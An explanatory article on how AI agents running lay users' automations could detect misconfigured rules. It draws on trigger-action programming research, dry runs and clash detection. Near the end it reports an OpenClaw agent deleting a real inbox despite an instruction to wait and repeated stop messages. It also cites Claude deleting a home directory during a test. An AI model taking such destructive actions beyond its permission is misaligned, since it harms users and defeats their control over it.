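# When an AI agent should question automations set up by non-expert users

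## What these automations are and what the agent has to decide

An automation is a standing instruction that software carries out on a schedule or whenever a certain event occurs. For example, one automation might mute a phone every night, and another might copy every incoming receipt into a spreadsheet. People without technical training now build many automations, and AI agents increasingly run them. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as e-mail, a calendar or a customer database. An automation's owner is the person who configured it and on whose behalf the agent runs it.

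Owners do not always configure what they want. Suppose a shop owner sets up the instruction "when an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, send the final notice". The agent checks the invoices every night, and the condition stays true from day 31 until the customer pays, so the agent sends another final notice each night. A customer who pays on the afternoon of day 45 has received fourteen of them, though the owner wanted to send only one. No step failed and no error message appeared, because the agent did exactly what the configuration called for.

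### How lay people build automations

The simplest automation is a single if-then rule. The "if" part, or trigger, starts the rule, and the "then" part, or action, is what the rule does. IFTTT ("If This Then That") is a consumer service for such rules and says it has more than 32 million users. A typical rule sends a phone notification when a weather service forecasts rain. Owners used to pick the trigger and the action from menus. Now they can type "mute my phone every night at 10:30", and a chat assistant assembles the rule and shows it to them so they can check, for instance, that 10:30 means the evening. For smart homes, an owner can describe a bedtime routine in one sentence in the Google Home app, and Google's Gemini model turns it into an automation that the owner can adjust before saving. The trigger can now also be something a home camera detects, described in the owner's own words,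 according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

An automation with one trigger and one action cannot express much, as *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) points out for smart-home reminders. Visual workflow builders such as Zapier and n8n can express more. The owner connects blocks on a screen, and data passes from one block to the next. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a public n8n example that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, has a language model sort each message into a category such as urgent, inquiry or billing, and saves a suitable reply as a draft. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) says such platforms target "trained end users", so workflow owners have often had some practice. That may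 be changing, since n8n's *Use AI Workflow Builder* describes a feature that builds the whole workflow from a plain description of the goal.

An owner can also define an automation by writing an instruction to an agent instead of using rules or blocks. When OpenAI added Tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, Fortune (2025) described reminders and daily news summaries. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* now covers tasks that run on a schedule, tasks that start when an e-mail or chat message arrives, and tasks that watch for a change, such as the delivery of a parcel. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent product, the Claude model saves the owner's prompt as the task's instructions and runs them at each scheduled time (Anthropic, *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*).

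All of these routes can start from a sentence, so an AI system often translates the owner's wish into the configuration, and it makes mistakes of its own. *FARM* (2026), a paper on generating if-then rules, describes AI builders that turn vague requests into rules that are "syntactically valid but semantically misaligned with user goals". The owner may never have looked closely at the part that is wrong, so an agent that finds an odd detail in a configuration cannot assume that somebody chose it.

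### What changes when an agent runs the steps

A conventional program that runs the invoice rule subtracts one date from another, compares the result with 30 and sends a file, whatever the file contains. The program cannot detect that the rule makes no sense, because nothing in it represents what a final notice is for. A language model has learned from text in which the final notice comes last, so it may detect that sending one every night makes no sense, but it may also miss this.

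Anthropic defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what users want, "rather than following a fixed script". This is hard with automations because the agent sees only what the owner configured, which may not be what the owner wants.

How much an agent can notice depends on how much of the automation it runs. Zapier lets owners mix fixed steps with AI steps in one workflow. If a fixed step passes overdue invoices one at a time to an agent that writes the e-mails, the agent sees only a single late invoice and a sensible request. An agent that runs the whole routine sees the list, the schedule, and perhaps the outbox.

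Often no person checks the model's output before it reaches an outside service, such as e-mail or a database. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public n8n workflows with language-model components. In 68.32% of them, the output could reach an outside service with no human approval step that the researchers could detect. Only 2.78% had such a step before an outside action. The study covered the design of shared templates rather than their live use, so some owners may add approvals later. On Zapier, too, an AI step's tools run without confirmation by default, though the owner can require approval for any of them. Approval would be of limited help with the invoice rule, because on the first night the owner sees one final notice to one late customer, and it looks right.

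### Misspecification and underspecification

The shop owner's rule is an example of misspecification. The configuration is complete and can run, but it does something other than what the owner wants. In underspecification, the configuration leaves out something the agent needs in order to know what the owner wants. If the shop owner had written "when an invoice is badly overdue, send the final notice", the agent would have had to ask or guess how many days counted as "badly overdue".

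*LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with details removed, uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information and treats requests with several valid readings as ambiguous. For automations, one word can cover both, because in either case a careful reader of the configuration can see that something is undecided.

The boundary with misspecification is less clear than the definitions suggest. The invoice rule arguably leaves something out too, namely the word "once". But the nightly schedule already sets how often the rule runs, so the agent never sees a blank field or a choice between readings that would reveal the gap.

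Most research on clarification (asking the owner what they want before acting) concerns underspecified requests. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask about ambiguous questions and found that they mostly answer directly, even though they often recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to choose which questions to ask about software tasks with missing details. The overview of clarification tests in *AgentAbstain* (2026) also mostly covers underspecification, and reports that agents tend to invent a missing value instead of asking for it.

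There is less research on requests that are complete but wrong, and it deals with one-off tasks. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes both instructions that omit something essential and instructions with plausible but misleading content, and builds test cases for the misleading kind. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user sees an error message about a missing software package, concludes that the package isn't installed, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling the package as asked doesn't fix the error. *XYBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes the stated request from the intended one.

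*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to misspecification. It tests the "XY problem", in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution X when the real need is Y. It takes tasks from six existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to each one. Across five models, which newer versions have since replaced, scores fell in 29 of the 30 pairings of model and benchmark, by up to 46.7% in relative terms. *XYEval* kept the original, correct task description and phrased the bad advice as a suggestion, so an agent could always check one against the other. The shop owner's agent has a harder job in one respect, because the invoice rule is an instruction and the agent has no correct version to check it against.

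This matters for products that already ask questions. The *Zapier Agents* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, records that these agents work in the background and turn to the user when they meet a blocker, an error or an ambiguity. The invoice rule produces none of these, so it would not prompt them to ask.

### What the agent can do

Tests of chat-style assistants usually sort responses into a few types. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, uses three: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed a gap. An agent running a standing automation has more options. It can act tonight and raise the matter before tomorrow's run, or carry out only some of the steps.

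| Option | What happens to the late customer | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Run as written | Gets a notice tonight and every night until payment | Nothing, until a customer complains |
| Run and report a doubt | Gets tonight's notice | The rule will send the same notice again tomorrow |
| Ask first | Gets nothing until the owner answers | The agent needs to know: one notice per invoice, or one per night? |
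| Do only the harmless part | Gets nothing yet; the agent lists the invoices and drafts the letters | Drafts are ready for review |
| Hold | Gets nothing | The agent has stopped, and why |
| Silently change the configuration | Gets one notice and no more | Nothing |

Deference means running the automation as written, or accepting the owner's decision after the agent has raised a doubt. Pushback means telling the owner that the configuration looks mistaken, and why, while leaving the decision to them. Abstention means withholding an action and saying so, whether by refusing or by asking, so "ask first" is both clarification and abstention. In guidance to its own models, Anthropic favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

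An agent that considered the nightly notices and decided to respect the owner's wording sends the same e-mails as an agent that noticed nothing, so an observer can't easily tell them apart.

An agent with editing rights could also change the configuration silently. This would often work, and here the agent's guess would be right. But the owner would still believe the rule was fine as they had configured it, might copy it for a second shop, and would have no chance to correct the agent when it guessed wrong.

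The right choice can also change from one night to the next. On the first night, the owner wants the notice sent under either reading, so sending it and reporting the doubt does no harm and gives the owner a day to answer. Holding it would only delay a notice that is due. On the second night, sending the same notice is a mistake. It is also an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can fully undo, because the shop cannot take back an e-mail even if it apologises.

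Questions still interrupt the user, so an agent has to avoid asking about things that are fine while catching what is wrong. The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how disruptive the question would be. Anthropic considers striking this balance one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents. The agent also has to distinguish gaps it can fill by looking things up from matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

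### Why an automation differs from a chat request

In a chat, a person asks for something once and reads the answer, so a shop owner who gets a clumsy final notice can ask for another draft. An automation repeats, so one wrong rule applied to twenty late customers over fourteen nights produces 280 letters. Repetition also makes an early question more useful, since one answer settles every later run, but an agent that forgets the answer will ask again the next day.

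An agent may not remember its previous runs. The AI Agent Index records that Zapier's standalone agents, which the company is now moving into its main editor, keep no memory between sessions. If an agent like that handles a late invoice each night, it won't know that a final notice went out yesterday unless it checks the sent mail. OpenAI's monitoring tasks, by contrast, can use the results of previous runs.

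The owner is usually absent when the agent runs. Claude's scheduled tasks run even while the owner's computer is asleep. In Anthropic's design, questions come at setup, while the owner is still there, and the results are reviewed afterwards. In ChatGPT, sending a message or changing outside data may need approval, and the task then pauses until the owner looks at it. Other designs normally send the owner no message. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the agent software OpenClaw, which by default wakes its agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If the agent answers that all is well, the software hides the message from the owner. That spares the owner dozens of empty reports a day, but the owner also hears nothing when the agent has overlooked a problem.

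A rule that was right when the owner set it up can also become wrong as circumstances change. If the shop starts to offer payment by instalments, invoices will stay open for months by agreement, and customers who are paying on time will get final notices. The owner may not remember that the rule exists. An agent that checks whether a task still has a purpose could catch this. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that act on their own, reports that the instructions in Letta Code, an agent program, tell background runs that have become obsolete to stop without notifying anyone. That works well for an outdated reminder, but if an agent wrongly judged the invoice rule obsolete, the shop would stop chasing its debts without the owner being told.

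## The mistakes people make when they configure automations

Most of the evidence about these mistakes comes from research on trigger-action programming, the academic name for writing if-then rules, and most of that research deals with smart homes. Conventional software ran the rules, rather than an AI agent. The findings should still apply to agents fairly well, because they concern what people write and what they expect it to do, and neither depends much on what carries out the rule.

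### Confusing a moment with a stretch of time

Studies repeatedly find that people confuse two kinds of trigger, events and states. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguished the two, which earlier work had treated alike. An event happens at an instant, such as when the door opens, while a state lasts and is either true or false at any given moment, such as whether the door is open. The wording of the two triggers is almost the same, but a rule that starts when the door opens acts once, while a rule that depends on the door being open might act once or keep acting until somebody shuts it.

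Actions differ in a similar way. Some are instantaneous, such as sending an e-mail. Extended actions, such as brewing a pot of coffee, take a while and then finish by themselves. Sustained actions, such as switching on a light, leave something changed until another instruction changes it back. An owner who wants "lights on in the evening" may think of that as one wish, but it takes two rules, one to turn the lights on and another to turn them off.

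Huang and Cakmak ran two user studies on these differences. People disagreed about what a given rule would do and made errors when writing rules to produce a particular behaviour. Combining triggers also causes problems. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, repeat Huang and Cakmak's example of someone who wants an e-mail whenever they get to work on time. The rule "if I arrive at work and it is 9am" joins two events, so it works only if the person arrives at exactly nine. When a rule joins two states ("the door is open and the light is on"), it is unclear whether it should act once or continuously. It makes sense to combine one event with one or more states, such as arriving at work while it is before nine.

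In the overdue-invoice rule, the shop owner confused an event with a state. The owner expected one notice when the invoice passed the 30-day limit, which is an event. But "more than 30 days overdue" is a state, and it is still true at each nightly check.

Researchers call this bug "repeated triggering". *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software goes through its rules in cycles and repeats an action if the state that triggered it lasts longer than one cycle. In an example the paper takes from an earlier study, a rule meant to order a pizza when the owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop orders many pizzas.

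Zancanaro and colleagues suspected that people without programming experience might not be fully aware of these cycles, and they tested two remedies. The first was to replace the usual "if" in some rules with "when" for events and "while" for states. The second was an explanation of how the software keeps re-checking its rules. One group read this explanation, and another read only a description of how rules are put together. Participants saw eight situations and judged whether the rules in each would achieve that situation's goal. The "when" and "while" wording improved people's understanding of what the rules would do. The evidence for the explanation was weaker, though the explanation seemed to help people spot rules that would fail.

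*Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023), a small study, suggests that ordinary language doesn't reliably distinguish events from states. It asked 11 Italian speakers with no programming experience to think aloud as they composed triggers for 24 everyday situations. Half of the situations called for an event (close the window as rain begins) and half for a state (keep the umbrella open during the rain). "As soon as" clearly conveyed an instant and "while" a duration, but "if" and "when", the words people use most, were ambiguous. The sample was too small to show how common the confusion is, but a follow-up study by the same researchers involved 85 non-programmers. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025) reports that such users often confuse events with states and that this leads to critical errors in triggers.

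This matters more when an AI system builds the rule from a typed sentence, which will probably begin with "if" or "when". "When an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, send the final notice" can mean sending it once, on the day the invoice passes the 30-day limit, or sending it every night for as long as the debt lasts. The system has to pick one reading, and the owner may not realise there was a choice.

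### Other ways for a rule to go wrong

Some bad rules have causes other than confusion about time. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) identifies ten classes of bug, including repeated triggering, and groups them under control flow (which steps run, and in what order), timing, and users' inaccurate expectations. In an online study, 153 people read rules written by the researchers, half of which contained a bug, and predicted what each rule would do. For most of the bug classes, people found it harder to predict the behaviour of a rule that contained the bug.

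Participants in that study read rules rather than writing them, so it is a fair model of an owner reviewing a rule that an AI builder has assembled. If people are worse at predicting what buggy rules will do than what sound ones will do, the owner's check is least reliable for the rules that most need it. An owner may therefore approve a rule they have misunderstood.

Palekar and colleagues compiled a similar list of nine classes of mistake from earlier studies. To see whether real products prevent these mistakes, two researchers independently tried example rules on eight services as they stood in January 2019: Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier.

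| Mistake | Example | Services that allowed it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Lights go on at 6 p.m.; no rule turns them off at midnight | 8 |
| Clashing rules | One rule locks all doors at night; another unlocks the door when someone comes home | 8 |
| Chained rules | A rule e-mails the owner, which sets off another rule that runs on every new e-mail | 6 |
| Two events joined | "If I arrive at work and it is 9am" | 0 |
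| Two states joined | "If the door is open and the light is on" | 0 |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. while the owner is still out | 3 |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors at 9 p.m. but not the basement door | 6 |
| Private information leaks | A rule posts the text of each private message publicly on Facebook | 8 |
| Outsiders gain control | A new Instagram photo by anyone in the area turns on a light | 7 |

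The zeros in the table make the services look better at preventing mistakes than they are. Only Stringify and SmartRules deliberately stopped people from joining two events or two states. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule, and SmartRules gave users no way to build one. The other six avoided the mistake because they lacked the feature that makes it possible.

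The figure for missing triggers also understates the problem. Palekar and colleagues treated the mistake as impossible on a service that didn't let users combine two triggers. But a user of such a service can still write "if it is 11pm, turn off the porch light" and come home late to a dark porch, and can't fix the rule by adding a second trigger.

None of the eight services did anything about rules that make logical sense but may not be what the owner meant. The products have changed a good deal since 2019, and several now build the rule from a sentence. This prevents some wrong clicks, but the sentence "turn off the porch light at 11" contains no more information about nights when the owner comes home late than the same rule chosen from a menu.

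Several of these mistakes involve more than one rule, so they are hard for the owner to see when writing a rule. *SHACR* (2026), a paper on resolving clashes between smart-home rules, describes an apartment entrance with three rules that are each correct alone but together leave the apartment unsecured. Even a mistake in a single rule may go unnoticed for some time. Palekar and colleagues note that a user may notice a problem only when the house does something strange, and then has to work out which of many rules caused it.

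### What people get wrong in practice

Experiments show which rules people misread when a researcher shows them one. Researchers have also studied requests for help and rules from real homes to find out what people write themselves.

In a 2016 paper, Nandi and Ernst examined 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform. Using software that infers from a rule's action which triggers it needs, they found that 80% of the rules had too few triggers to behave correctly. Palekar and colleagues describe openHAB as a system for technically skilled people, so its users are not typical owners, though beginners would probably do no better. A missing trigger could lead to unexpected behaviour, but the study's figure doesn't show how many of these rules ever misbehaved in somebody's house.

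*Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied people who already knew they had a problem. The researchers collected 438 forum discussions from six months of 2022 about automations in Home Assistant, a free smart-home platform on which users can define automations in a structured text file. Many of its users have no programming background. The researchers kept the 190 discussions in which the person had posted the file and accepted a concrete answer. In 129 of these (68%), the person had written an automation that didn't work and wanted to know why. In another 52, they asked how to build something, and in the remaining nine, they wanted to improve a working automation.

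Anik and colleagues traced 73 of the 190 problems to the action part of the automation, 43 to the trigger and 24 to the conditions. The remaining 50 involved several parts or didn't clearly belong to one. Action problems may be common because Home Assistant allows elaborate actions, with loops, branches and pauses. Two of the eight most common fixes only corrected formatting, in quotation marks and indentation. Others were more substantial, such as replacing one type of trigger with another or calculating a value correctly. The researchers also ran six existing checking tools on the faulty files. The tools detected at most 14 of the 129 problems and fixed none.

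Forum posts leave out the mistakes that nobody notices. The 129 people whose automations didn't work had all noticed the failure and cared enough to ask about it. The shop owner would not have posted, at least until a customer complained, because the invoice rule seemed to the owner to be working. So the study probably overstates the share of mistakes that are formatting errors and broken calculations, and understates the share that are rules that run smoothly but do the wrong thing.

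When a workflow includes a language model, its owner can also forget to specify what should happen if the model's output is bad. Tang and colleagues searched their 6,003 public n8n workflows for settings that deal with a failed step. About 30% of the workflows (1,829) had at least one, but the researchers could connect such a setting to the output of a language model in only about 11% (684).

Most of these settings apply to a single step. They let the workflow continue after an error, divert the error, retry the step, or pass something along even when the normal output is missing. Of the 5,383 places where Tang and colleagues counted some kind of error handling, only 111 were steps that halt the workflow with an error. There were only 100 triggers that start a separate workflow when another one fails.

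Even a workflow with good error handling may let a bad answer through, because a language model can produce something wrong without raising an error. Tang and colleagues give the example of an invoice workflow that writes an incomplete amount into a database. Another workflow might send a customer's request to the wrong department. However, the 11% probably understates how much protection there is, because many workflows check or sort the model's output with an ordinary if-branch, which doesn't count as error handling unless it leads to one of these settings. If a template has no protection, a lay owner who copies it and fills in the account details will have none either, and probably won't notice.

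### How much lay people get right

People without training can write rules. Ur and colleagues ran a usability test with 226 participants in 2014 and found that inexperienced users quickly learned to create rules with several triggers or actions. Andrao and colleagues cite further studies in which people managed this regardless of their experience. Most of the behaviours people want are also simple. Ur and colleagues collected 1,590 smart-home rules from more than 300 online workers, and 77.9% of the behaviours needed only one trigger and one action.

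These results are compatible with the error studies because the two measure somewhat different things. In a usability test, the researchers supply the goal and the participant has to express it as a rule. Many of the mistakes in the table arise earlier, when the owner hasn't thought about late nights out or the basement door, and others arise later, when a second rule interacts with the first. Even a simple rule can be unsafe, such as the invoice rule, which has one trigger and one action.

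Performance also varies a great deal from task to task. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, by McCall, Zeng and colleagues, surveyed 447 people and asked them to write policies for a smart home, which state what should always or never be true. More than 90% of participants wrote a suitable policy for some situations, but nobody did for others. Success at spotting troublesome patterns in rules also varied widely. An agent therefore can't decide whether to question a rule just by classing its owner as competent or incompetent, since the same person may do well with one rule and badly with the next.

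People who build spreadsheets also program without thinking of it as programming, and their mistakes have been studied for longer. Raymond Panko, who spent decades collecting audits and experiments on spreadsheet errors, reported that most working spreadsheets contain mistakes and that the people who build them are far too confident that they don't. An error rate per cell can't be converted into an error rate per rule, so the overconfidence is the more useful finding here. If people who write automation rules are similarly overconfident, an owner who says an automation is fine may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

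### Rules that look risky and aren't

Suspicious rules are easier to count than harmful ones, and the two counts differ widely. In an earlier study, researchers analysed applets (IFTTT's name for its rules) that users had shared on the company's website, and estimated that up to half of them could leak private information or let outsiders control something they shouldn't. They labelled each trigger and action according to who could observe it or set it off. A rule has a potential secrecy violation if information flows from a private trigger to a more public action. For example, a rule that posts to Facebook whenever something moves at the front door may reveal when the owner comes home. A rule has a potential integrity violation if an untrusted trigger controls a trusted action. For example, if a rule unlocks the house when an e-mail arrives containing a certain word, somebody might guess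 the word.

*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) applied an updated version of this method to rules that people had actually installed. The researchers recruited 28 users from home-automation forums, who had 732 applets between them. The automatic analysis flagged about 57% of the applets, about the same share as before. The researchers then looked at each kind of rule in context, using details such as the title the user had given it, and found that just over 3% of all the applets could realistically lead to harm through a leak and 8.6% posed a serious risk of outside control.

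Even if no applet had both problems, roughly four in five of the flagged rules had no realistic risk of either kind. An agent that questioned every flagged rule would interrupt its owner over more than half of all rules, and would usually be wrong to do so. The owners would not have welcomed the questions either. Participants in the study cared about security and privacy in general, but they mostly weren't worried about these harms in their own rules, even after the researchers had explained them. McCall and colleagues similarly found that people did not necessarily regard the patterns that checking tools flag as undesirable.

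Twenty-eight enthusiasts are a narrow sample, and the researchers themselves judged which risks were realistic. The analysis also covered only leaks and outside control, so it would have missed the problem with the invoice rule, which sends the right letter to the right customer but too often. The low figures therefore don't show that most rules do what their owners want.

Cobb and colleagues also found a problem that the automatic analysis had missed. Many applets monitored other people, such as relatives, friends or neighbours who used or passed a smart device, possibly without realising it. The owner may have configured exactly what they wanted, in which case the rule is not a misspecification. But the people it monitors have reason to object, so an agent might still have cause to raise it.

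### Which mistakes the configuration reveals

Palekar and colleagues sorted their nine classes of mistake by how much software could do about each without consulting the user. Logic alone is enough to identify a rule that joins two events or two states as a mistake. For example, no owner would plausibly want an e-mail only on days when they arrive at exactly nine, so software can reject that rule or offer a better one.

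Software can detect the patterns in five other classes (missing reversals, clashing rules, chained rules, leaks and outside control), but it can't tell whether the owner minds. A light with no rule to turn it off may be an oversight, or the owner may like to turn it off by hand. A rule that copies photos to Facebook might expose a private picture, or sharing those pictures might be why the owner set it up. Cases like these make up the gap between 57% and the much smaller number of risky applets in Cobb and colleagues' study.

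Repeated triggering is not among Palekar and colleagues' nine classes, but it behaves the same way. The rule "while the freezer door is open, send me an alert every five minutes" is correct, yet it has the same structure as the invoice rule: a lasting state repeatedly triggers the same message. A program that checked only structure would have to flag both rules or neither. The difference is the word "final" in the invoice rule, which a language model can take into account.

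Missing triggers and missing actions are the hardest mistakes to detect, because often nothing in the rule looks odd. Nandi and Ernst's software could find missing triggers when the action showed what the rule should respond to, but nothing in "turn off the porch light at 11" shows that the rule should depend on whether the owner is out. If a rule locks the front and back doors at nine, only someone who knows that there is also a basement door, and that the owner wants it locked, can tell that the rule is wrong. Wrong values can be just as hard to detect. If a shop gives its customers 60 days' grace and the owner typed 30 from habit, the rule is still complete, consistent and normal for a shop.

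## How an agent can notice that a configuration is wrong

An agent can check an automation in several ways before its first run and keep checking while it runs. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from smart homes, where conventional programs did the checking, or from tests of agents on one-off tasks.

### Reading the rule for known bug patterns

The easiest check is to read a single rule and compare it with mistakes that researchers have already catalogued, such as Brackenbury and colleagues' ten classes of bug. To find repeated triggering, the agent looks for a trigger that stays true from one check to the next, combined with an action whose effects add up. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees changes nothing if it is already at 20, but sending an e-mail again gives the recipient a duplicate. The invoice rule fits this pattern, but so does the freezer alarm, which is correct, so a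 match should only make the agent look more closely.

*Empirical evaluation of LLMs in predicting fixes of Configuration bugs* (2025), a study of how well language models repair smart-home automations, lists incorrect syntax, misused variables, mismatched trigger conditions and inconsistent definitions of a device's state as faults. Bad syntax usually stops an automation from running, so the owner finds out, but an automation with a mismatched trigger condition can run for months without the owner noticing the fault.

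Besides omissions such as the basement door, reading a single rule can't reveal trouble that arises only when a second rule is present.

### Looking for clashes between rules

Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, describe a home with two sensible rules. One turns on the TV when the owner sends a voice message on a Thursday, so that a live show is on when they get home. The other opens the window when the TV comes on and the temperature is above 30°C. On a hot Thursday, the voice message opens a window in an empty house, although nobody wrote a rule to do that. Chi and colleagues use the term "covert triggering" for cases like this, where one rule's action sets off another rule.

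Two rules are self-disabling when the first triggers the second and the second undoes the first. Suppose one rule turns on the air conditioner when someone arrives at the front door on a hot day, and another turns it off when the electricity meter passes a limit. If the air conditioner pushes the meter past the limit, it turns off as soon as it comes on. In a loop, each rule triggers the other. If one rule turns the lights on below 30 lux (a measure of brightness) and another turns them off above 50, lights that are bright enough to pass 50 will flash on and off. Chi and colleagues warn that this could damage the lights and cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

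A program can test for all of this without knowing what the rules are for. For covert triggering, it checks whether the first rule's action can activate the second rule's trigger, either directly or through something a sensor measures, such as room temperature. It then checks whether the conditions of both rules can hold at the same time. Self-disabling also requires that the second action reverses the first. A loop requires that the rules trigger each other and take opposite actions on the same device.

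Chi and colleagues built these tests into a prototype called HomeGuard, which compares each new app with the apps already in the home, so the owner has to decide only once, at installation. They tried it on 90 public apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. In one chain they found, the first app turns on some power outlets when a sensor detects motion, the second changes the home's mode when a switch comes on, and the third restores that mode's lock settings. Together, the three apps can unlock a door when the sensor detects motion.

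iRuler, a tool by Wang, Datta and colleagues, in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), searches for such chains more systematically. It first builds a model of the home in which every device has a state, as do the time and the temperature of each room, and every rule is a step from one state to another. Starting from each combination of device states, it tries sequences of steps up to a fixed length (15 in the paper's example) and looks for one that ends badly, such as a door that unlocks right after a rule has locked it. Computer scientists call this model checking. A second program, an SMT solver, works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. It rules out sequences that could never happen, such as one that needs the same room to be above 30°C and below 20°C at once.

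Wang and colleagues applied iRuler to rules from IFTTT's website. One rule phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar, and another added an appointment whenever they missed a call. A user who let one call go to voicemail would get call after call while the calendar filled with appointments. The longest loop involved nine rules in a set of 30, and an owner would be unlikely to find it by reading the rules.

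Since users' installed rules are private, the researchers assembled artificial sets of 2 to 60 rules, choosing popular rules more often. Of these sets, 66% had at least one possible problem. The most common was the same action running twice, which is unsurprising on a site where many people publish rules that do the same job. The researchers couldn't see the extra conditions that some people add to their rules, so they assumed that any action that might trigger another rule would do so. The share of real homes with a harmful clash is therefore probably well below 66%.

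The hardest part was working out which actions affect which triggers. A program has to learn, for example, that locking a door doesn't change the humidity. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the descriptions of triggers and actions, and it removed 72% of the false links but also missed about 9% of the real ones. A language model should do better because it has already learned facts like heaters warming rooms. However, *SHACR*, which uses a language model to interpret rules, acknowledges that the model's reasoning varies from run to run.

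None of these searches would flag the invoice rule in a shop that has no other rules, because it has nothing to clash with.

### Doing a dry run on past data

A dry run shows what an automation would have done on past data. Suppose that on Monday 40 customers each have one invoice more than 30 days overdue, and none of them pays before the weekend. The agent applies the rule to each night's records from Monday to Friday and lists every notice the automation would have sent.

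| Night | Notices under the rule | Notices the owner wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 40 |
| Tuesday to Friday, each night | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

With *n* late customers and *k* nights, the rule sends *n* × *k* notices where the owner wanted *n*, so the surplus is *n* × (*k* − 1), which is 160 here. The agent doesn't have the right-hand column, which only the owner knows. But it can group the 200 notices by customer and find that each customer would have received the same "final" notice five times. That repetition is much easier to recognise as a mistake than the wording of the rule.

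The dry run has to cover more than one night, because on Monday alone the rule correctly sends 40 notices to 40 late customers. The agent also has to reconstruct which invoices were unpaid each night. If it applied today's list to last week, it would leave out everyone who has paid since.

Even a careful dry run of automated payment reminders can mislead. Replaying a past week in which no reminders went out overstates the number of repeats, because some customers would have paid after the first one. If a second rule reacts to outgoing mail, it won't run, because the dry run sends none. Past data also can't include instalment plans that the shop hasn't introduced yet. And if the owner typed 30 days but gives customers 60, the list of late payers will look ordinary to the agent, though the owner might recognise some names that shouldn't be on it.

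The trial itself must be unable to do harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a test that deleted real files. Telling an agent to pretend to act is therefore weak protection. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the data and no access to tools that send or delete.

### Comparing the stated purpose with the steps

Many automations have a name, a description or a note from the owner, and the agent can compare these with what the steps do. Wang and colleagues give the example of an IFTTT rule whose title describes a phone call when a door opens "during sleeping hours". If the steps place the call at any hour, either the title or the rule is wrong. Chi and colleagues describe SmartAuth, a security tool that similarly compares a smart-home app's code with its description to find apps that have more access than they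 need.

Comparing a rule with its owner's notes can reveal wrong values, which the other checks mostly miss. If the owner's note on the invoice rule says "after the 60 days' grace", the 30 days in the trigger is suspect. A note such as "last letter before we call the debt collector" would also make the nightly repeats look wrong, because a last letter should be sent only once.

The most useful text is often the sentence the owner typed when an AI system built the rule, if the product keeps it. A name that the AI system wrote afterwards is much less useful, because it was derived from the configuration and will repeat any mistake there. Owners also rename things, copy templates and forget to update notes. *SHACR* warns that misleading or incomplete rule descriptions can lead its model to overlook unsafe conflicts and suggest unsafe repairs. A mismatch between the text and the configuration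 is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, though the mistake may be in the text. A match is weaker evidence that the configuration is correct.

### Watching for surprises at run time

Some mistakes appear only when the automation runs on real data, and existing products already detect the crudest of them. Zapier's *Choose your Zaps' flood protection limit* explains that when a trigger returns more than 100 records at once, the service holds the runs until the owner decides whether to release them. *Zap runs held as Google Sheets returned too many items at once*, a thread on Zapier's community forum, gives sorting a spreadsheet as one cause, because the automation treats old rows that have moved as new. A Microsoft tool that copies an organisation's user accounts to the cloud has a similar safeguard. If a run would delete too many objects (500 by default), the tool stops before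 deleting any and e-mails the administrator.

An agent can apply limits like these without understanding the owner's purpose, but for the same reason they miss many problems. The invoice rule sends 40 notices every night, which is well under Zapier's limit and involves no sudden jump. If the agent had a record of the previous run, it could compare the recipients and find that the same 40 people were getting notices again.

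An automation that works in a trial can fail on real data, as a case from February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had been using an OpenClaw agent to go through a test inbox. This worked for weeks, according to Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). Yue then gave the agent a real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting mail. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and that the instruction to wait was lost. Yue sent three messages from a phone, about a minute apart, telling the agent to stop, then ran to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire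 inbox, while the loss was hundreds of e-mails according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

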